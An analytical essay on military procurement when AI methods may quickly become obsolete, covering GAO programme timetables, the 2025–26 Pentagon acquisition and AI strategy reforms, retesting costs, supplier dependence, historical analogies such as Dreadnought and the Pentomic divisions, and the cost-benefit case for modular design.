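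*Dreadnought* made every older battleship look obsolete, and Britain owned more of those than anyone else. British critics complained that the navy had given up its lead and let Germany compete on almost equal terms. Germany redesigned its next battleships, and the first, *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, 34 months after *Dreadnought*. For much of that time, Britain had too few ships of the new type to exploit the advantage in a war.

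Yet holding back would probably not have protected Britain's older fleet. The United States had approved two battleships armed only with heavy guns in 1905, and Japan had already begun one, though a shortage of guns forced it to fit a mixed armament, so some navy was going to build such a ship within a few years. By moving first, Britain could use its large shipyards before its rivals were ready, and it still had clearly more dreadnoughts than Germany when war began in 1914. Its lasting advantage came from its capacity to build ships, because other navies soon adopted the design.

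The comparison with AI is limited because a new method devalues existing equipment much less if that equipment can run it. An old battleship could not become a dreadnought through a simple upgrade, whereas the standard F-16s in DARPA's tests received an AI pilot through an added kit. If a force owns thousands of drones whose chips are too weak for terminal guidance, they would lose value as Britain's older battleships did in 1906, unless the drones have room for a better chip.

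## Defence planning and procurement when methods may be replaced

Whether equipment can run a new AI method depends largely on what its buyers wrote in the specification. For a major American weapon, the specification is often written more than ten years before the first unit receives the weapon.

### Timetables from 30 days to 12 years

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time from the start of a major programme to its first usable version at just over 12 years. The 43 programmes that had delivered a usable version took about 11 years on average, and 17 others expected to take more than 12. GAO thinks the average will rise again, because several programmes have postponed important tests without changing their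 delivery dates.

AI developers and the Pentagon's own software offices work to much shorter timetables:

| Timetable | Length |
|---|---|
| Major weapon programme, start to first usable version | just over 12 years on average |
| Rapid route for prototypes and early fielding | 5 years, in principle |
| Budget, from first plans to spending | about 2 years |
| Software route, first spending to first usable version | 1 year |
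| Median time one AI model leads Epoch AI's index | about 7 weeks |
| Pentagon target for deploying a newly released model | 30 days |

About 90 leads of seven weeks would fit into a 12-year programme.

The budget cycle delays even a manager who notices a new method at once. If she learns in December 2026 that a system needs a better chip, she will usually have missed the budget request for the fiscal year that starts in October 2027. The money will then normally arrive in October 2028, almost two years after she learned of the need. Moving money from another programme sooner may require congressional approval.

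The budget process also encourages early commitment. According to a summary of GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) on the website Legis1, officials have to secure long-term funding before military leaders fully understand what they need. This gives officials a reason to sign large contracts quickly, so that nobody moves the money elsewhere. A large early contract also fixes the specification, which is a serious problem for a buyer whose method may soon be out of date.

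Software has its own procurement route, the software acquisition pathway. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes its two phases. In the planning phase, officials write strategies for buying, testing, securing and supporting the software, and they assess its value to users instead of fixing a list of requirements. In the execution phase, developers build, test and release it in short cycles. Pentagon rules call for a first version fit for operational use within a year of the first spending, and for new capabilities at least once a year after that. Since March 2025, this has also been the preferred route for software in weapons. Even with yearly updates, though, an aircraft's software has to run on chips, sensors and wiring that may stay the same for a decade.

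### What a new method devalues

The model itself loses value fastest. It still works as well as it did when the force bought it, at least until opponents learn to deceive it, but a rival can now field something better for the same money.

The loss on chips when a method is replaced depends on how specialised they are. A chip built for one kind of calculation may run the next method slowly or not at all. A general-purpose chip uses more power for the same work but is more likely to run the new method. Memory and electrical power also matter, since a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers. Lugo and Davis note that a model's speed and cost can vary greatly from one kind of chip to another, so a force cannot assume a method that works in a data centre will work in a vehicle.

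Labels lose value more easily than the recordings they describe. Boxes drawn around vehicles in drone video are useful for training a detector. A model that answers questions about the video in words needs different labels, or hardly any, but a military can still relabel the old video or use it to test the new model. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy lists data from two decades of operations among the advantages that no other military can copy (Department of War, 2026). That is probably true, but much of the data presumably comes from Iraq and Afghanistan, and it may be a poor guide to a war at sea against China.

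Test results describe one model, so they no longer apply when another replaces it. Test ranges, instruments and testers' skills remain useful, as do test cases that have stayed secret. Operators' training remains partly useful. Knowing that a particular model confuses two types of truck doesn't help once that model is gone, but the habit of checking a model's answers still does.

Sensors and networks keep most of their value when a method is replaced, because any method needs information and a way to deliver its results. An important exception is a radar that passes on only a list of detected objects, because it has discarded detail that a later method might use, as hand-designed features did in image recognition before AlexNet. A buyer who wants a sensor to outlast several methods should make sure its raw data remains available.

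### The acquisition reform of November 2025

On November 7, 2025, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced a reform of how the Pentagon buys weapons. The Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform* lists three memoranda and a longer strategy. The memoranda cover acquisition, joint requirements and arms sales to allies.

The main change in the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* is a new kind of manager, the portfolio acquisition executive, who controls a group of related systems instead of a single programme. These executives are meant to be freer to move money within the group, though some of that freedom still depends on Congress, and to relax a requirement if that speeds up delivery. The strategy also abolishes the process that required the armed services to agree on joint requirements.

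Hastings (2026), in *Discussion on Hegseth memo*, describes several rules that are relevant to changes of method. Under these rules, programmes should keep at least two qualified suppliers of critical parts through early production. They should also publish the specifications of their interfaces, the points where parts connect, so that an outside firm can replace a part without the original developer's help. Scorecards should count how often such replacements succeed. Where safety permits, test officials should define limits within which a programme can swap a part without requalifying the whole system. Hastings's briefing may follow an earlier draft of the memorandum, since it gives a shorter title than the signed version.

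Counting successful replacements is a particularly good idea, because almost any supplier can call its design modular. As part of the same reform, the Department of War promises companies "bigger, longer deals" to persuade them to build factories. This makes sense for munitions, whose makers need years of orders to pay for a production line, but a long deal for an AI model would commit the buyer to something that may be second-rate within months.

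### Does the AI strategy require new models within 30 days?

In the AI strategy he signed on January 9, 2026, Hegseth directs the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to agree a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He also makes deployment within 30 days a primary criterion for choosing models in future.

The memorandum therefore requires the ability to deploy a new model within 30 days, but does not order every office to use each new model by then. The law firm Holland & Knight summarises it this way, while Kane and Chaudhry describe it as requiring adoption. An office that found a new model unsuitable could keep the old one without disobeying, but a supplier that could not meet the schedule would be at a disadvantage in the next competition. Kane and Chaudhry report that a presidential memorandum of June 2026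 mandated deployment within a month, so the stricter reading may since have become policy.

Hegseth acknowledges the risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any testing or contracting rule not set by law. He also ordered programme managers to use modular designs whose parts outside firms can replace. These instructions make sense together for a force that mainly worries about falling behind, but less sense if the greater danger is an AI system giving a confident wrong answer during an operation.

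### Results by December 2026

GAO's July 2026 assessment describes programmes that mostly began under the old rules, so it provides a baseline for the reform but not yet evidence of its effects. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the five-year rapid route with immature technologies, and many then failed to deliver anything units could use. GAO contrasts them with the F-15EX fighter, which began with mature technologies and reached full production within five years. Three large programmes were ending or close to it, including a control system for GPS satellites that had taken more than 13 years and $7 billion. All three suffered from ordinary delays rather than displacement by a new AI method, though a change of method would only have worsened those delays.

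GAO recommended that programmes on the rapid route start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed. This is sensible for engines and radars but awkward for AI, because a method that has had years to mature is also closer to being out of date. A buyer can resolve the conflict by requiring mature sensors, chips and connections and choosing the model late.

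Most programmes told GAO that they used or planned a modular approach, but few had begun work on a simple first version that they could field early and improve. Most also reported staffing problems, and most had not replaced people who left. *Multi-sourcing, MOSA and producibility form next level defense acquisition reform*, an April 2026 commentary in Breaking Defense, observed that the reform's plans for modularity and multiple suppliers had received little attention.

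Kane and Chaudhry credit the AI strategy with removing barriers that should have been removed long ago. But the Pentagon missed the July deadline for the seven priority projects, and by mid-August it had made no statement about their progress. By December 2026, the clearest results of the two reforms were access to more models and wider authority for managers. Neither GAO nor Kane and Chaudhry report that units were receiving equipment sooner.

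### The cost of testing again

Before software can run on a military network, an official must accept its security risks by issuing an authorization to operate. Weapons also need safety and performance tests. Replacing a model puts much of the security and test evidence in doubt. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon's older AI systems did one task and stayed fixed, so testing them once before deployment was usually enough. Language models do many tasks, and their developers change them constantly.

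Testing every new model takes a lot of expert time. Suppose a commander wants 95 percent confidence that a model makes a serious error in fewer than one case in 100. If errors are independent, testers need about 300 cases without a serious error, because a model that fails one time in 100 would pass all 300 only about 5 percent of the time. At an hour of expert work per case, testing a new model every month would take 3,600 hours a year, or about two full-time experts for one task. A limit of one error in 1,000 would take about 20 experts. Testers can save time by reusing cases if no developer has seen them.

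A replacement model needs these tests even if its average score is higher. Suppose an old model misreads 10 of 100 radar reports and its replacement misreads 5, including 3 that the old one read correctly. Operators have learned to double-check the kinds of report that the old model got wrong, but they have no reason to suspect the 3 new errors. Kane and Chaudhry warn that hurried testing can defeat its own purpose, because operators bypass systems they do not trust.

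Official guidance on when to retest AI models is inadequate. Lugo and Davis traced a hypothetical AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning documents of the Pentagon's software pathway. The pathway supported modular work and general cybersecurity well, but offered weak guidance, or none, on managing training data, tracing a result to a particular model, deciding when to retrain and noticing a decline in performance. Other Pentagon documents fill some of these gaps, but each office has to find and interpret them for itself. One office might therefore test after every update while another tests the same model once a year.

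The most promising way to save time is to limit what the AI can affect. In DARPA's modified F-16s, the AI controls the jet through a kit that leaves the core software unchanged. If separate software enforces the limits on speed, height and distance from other aircraft, engineers can test those limits thoroughly and then change the AI as often as they like. This works for flight safety because the limits are easy to state. No such limit can stop a language model from recommending the wrong building, so a model used for targeting advice will need its recommendations tested again whenever it changes.

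Tests should also include tricks that opponents might use. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) describes a trial in which marines hid inside a cardboard box and approached an autonomous weapon without being detected. Plummer wants an independent team to try to break every AI system before it plays any part in an attack. Such testing is worthwhile for a system that stays in service for years, but it is hard to complete within 30 days, which is another reason to install a new model for experiments well before anyone relies on it in combat.

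### Dependence on one supplier

Until May 2026, the Pentagon had authorized only one supplier of leading AI models for its most secret networks. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it then raised the number to eight after a quarrel with Anthropic, which had tried to hold the Pentagon to restrictions on how it used Claude. The AI strategy had made such a conflict likely, because Hegseth wanted models without company rules that might restrict lawful military uses and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days.

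The dispute had nothing to do with a better method, but a unit that lost its supplier would still have to rewrite its prompts, adjust the harness and repeat its tests, much as it would if it switched to a better method. Having eight authorised suppliers protects the unit only if someone has already tried its tasks on another supplier's model. Several suppliers could also become unavailable at once, for instance if they all objected to the same contract terms or rented the same data centres.

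An open model that a force has already downloaded offers more protection, because nobody can switch it off. But the force must provide its own chips and accept a model some months behind the best. These drawbacks may be acceptable for tasks that must continue through any dispute.

Green (2026) suggests in *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved* that the Pentagon use AI tools to write most of its software itself. In an Army pilot, he built a system for searching about 60,000 pages of acquisition law and policy. It took him less than 20 hours over two weekends and about $1,700 in AI charges. A standard cost model put the same work at 6,000 to 7,000 hours, and Green estimates that a contractor would have charged $840,000 to $1.2 million.

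The comparison favours the AI because the cost model assumes that an engineer produces only about one and a half lines of code an hour, and because Green built a prototype rather than a system that soldiers' lives depend on. But even a much smaller saving would make it cheaper to connect new parts to old ones and to switch suppliers. Green would still buy access to the models from outside companies, so his plan reduces dependence on software contractors more than on AI developers.

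### Britain's separate timetables

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 proposed that the defence ministry take no more than two years to agree a contract for a major modular platform such as a ship, one year for an upgrade and three months for commercial technology. It also proposed spending at least a tenth of the equipment budget on novel technologies each year.

The American reform mostly gives one executive more freedom over a whole portfolio, while the British plan allows for a ship's hull and its software ageing at different rates. The British approach suits AI better, at least in principle. But its targets cover only the time needed to sign a contract, not the building and testing that follow. A contract signed in three months is of little use if accreditation takes two years.

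Ukraine, where new equipment can reach combat within weeks, has gone much further, partly because daily fighting immediately shows what works. A country at peace has to get that evidence from exercises, which are slower and more forgiving.

### The Pentomic divisions

An armed force can also move too early by organising itself around a technology that turns out to be useless in the wars it fights. In the 1950s the US Army expected to fight with tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Plummer recounts that the Army broke up its traditional regiments and gave each new "Pentomic" division five battle groups, which could spread out to survive a nuclear attack. It also rewrote its command and supply plans to match.

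The weapons proved politically unusable. Without them, the battle groups were too small to fight for long, and their scattered command posts could not direct them well. Plummer writes that the change took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the missions it actually had. He blames the Pentagon's planning and budgeting process for how long it took, but that process dates only from the early 1960s, when the Army was already abandoning the design.

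Nuclear explosives were one of the largest capability jumps on record, so the Army was right about the technology, but it wrongly assumed that political leaders would let it use the weapons. A planner who correctly predicts the next AI method could make the same mistake, for example by building units around autonomous weapons that the government later refuses to let them use.

Plummer's other main example is Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan in the early 2000s for formations with many automated and unmanned vehicles. The technology did not mature, and the programme was cancelled after costing tens of billions of dollars. Plummer concludes that the armed forces should use AI now for intelligence analysis, logistics and administration, but wait before reorganising around it.

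Plummer's examples are all failures or partial failures, so they cannot show how often early reorganisation succeeds. The American and Japanese navies gained a great deal by organising around aircraft carriers before anyone had proved them in a major war. The use of Claude in the Iran campaign, only months after Plummer wrote, also shows how soon an AI tool can matter in combat. But commanders added Claude to an existing system and staff, as Plummer recommends. This is easier to reverse than a reorganisation, because a headquarters can drop a disappointing model in an afternoon, while an army needs years to rebuild a division.

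### Ways to keep a choice open

Modular design is the most popular remedy, and it works if the next method fits the interface. A future model might need more memory or power, or a kind of data the interface does not carry. The two scores for GPT-6 Astra show how much the harness alone can affect performance. An interface designed around an older model could similarly hide a better model's advantage. Buyers can reduce the risk by giving modules access to raw data and leaving spare power, cooling and space. All of these cost money, and even a few extra grams shorten a small drone's flight.

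Contracts should be short for whatever loses value quickly and can be long for the rest. A force might sign for ten years of radar production and one year of access to an AI model. But suppliers charge more when they cannot count on renewal, and short contracts require officials to run more competitions, so one-year deals for everything would probably waste more money than they saved.

With staged commitments, the buyer pays for a small trial before deciding about the rest. DARPA did this when it tested dogfighting programs in a simulator before putting any in an aircraft. A trial helps only if the buyer is willing to stop afterwards. Stopping is difficult because buyers have an incentive to spend money before someone else takes it, so giving executives freedom to move funds may do more for staged buying than any new form of contract.

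Funding several approaches in parallel also costs least at an early stage. If two approaches each have an independent 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one will work is 75 percent. The approaches must be different, however. A rule that requires two suppliers protects against a factory fire or a dispute, but if both suppliers use the same method, a better method will displace both at once. For the same reason, a thousand identical drones should worry an armed force more than the price of each drone suggests.

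Officials can guard against wishful thinking by agreeing on triggers for review before they have a programme to defend. They might require a review when two independent groups have matched a new result, or when a new method beats the old one on the force's own tests at equal cost. To avoid repeating the Pentomic mistake, they could also require one if an expected technology has not been shown to work by a set date.

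A trigger should open a review, but never cancel a programme by itself. Suppose a product's method has an 8 percent chance of being displaced each year, and an alarm catches 80 percent of these changes. Suppose the alarm also sounds in 38 percent of the years without a change, which is the false-alarm rate Epoch AI's researchers found in their own test for faster progress. Only about 15 percent of its alarms would be correct. That is enough to justify a few weeks of checking, but far too little for scrapping a weapon.

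### When a modular system is worth its price

In a simple example, a fixed system costs 100 and is worth 160 to the force, but only 40 if a new method replaces the one it uses. A modular system costs 120 and is worth 150 in either case. Its connectors add weight and slow it slightly, so it is worth less than a fixed system whose method has not been replaced.

The fixed system brings a net gain of 60 if its method lasts and a net loss of 60 if it does not. If p is the chance of displacement, its expected gain is

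60 − 120p

The modular system always gains 30, while the fixed system has an expected gain of 60 − 120p, where p is the chance that its method is replaced. The two are equal when p is 25 percent, and above that the modular system is the better buy. One reasonable estimate of p for a product's method over seven years is 44 percent, which gives the fixed system an expected gain of about 7.

The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

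| Change to the example | Modular system wins above |
|---|---|
| None | 25 percent |
| Modular system costs 110 | 17 percent |
| Replacing and retesting the module costs 20 | 30 percent |
| Fixed system arrives sooner, adding 10 to its value in either case | 33 percent |
| New method fits the interface badly, so the modular system is worth 110 after displacement | 38 percent |
| Modular system costs 140 | 42 percent |
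| Displacement comes halfway through the system's life, so the fixed system is worth 100 | 50 percent |

At 44 percent, the modular system is the better choice in every row except the last, but several of these changes could easily happen together. If the modular system costs 140 and each replacement costs another 20, the threshold rises to 50 percent and the fixed system is the better choice. Cheaper retesting therefore strengthens the case for modular design, and a poorly chosen interface weakens it.

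How long the force will keep the system matters as much as its price. If the chance of displacement is 44 percent over seven years and the yearly rate is constant, the cumulative chance reaches 25 percent after about three and a half years. On the original figures, a fixed design is the better choice for a cheap drone that the force will buy and use up within two years, but a poor choice for an aircraft that will take ten years to arrive.

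The same figures limit what a trial is worth. At 44 percent, a buyer who knew in advance whether displacement was coming would always choose the right system and gain about 47 on average, 17 more than by always choosing the modular one. No real trial could reveal that much, so a trial would not be worth holding if its expense and the harm from waiting together came to more than 17.
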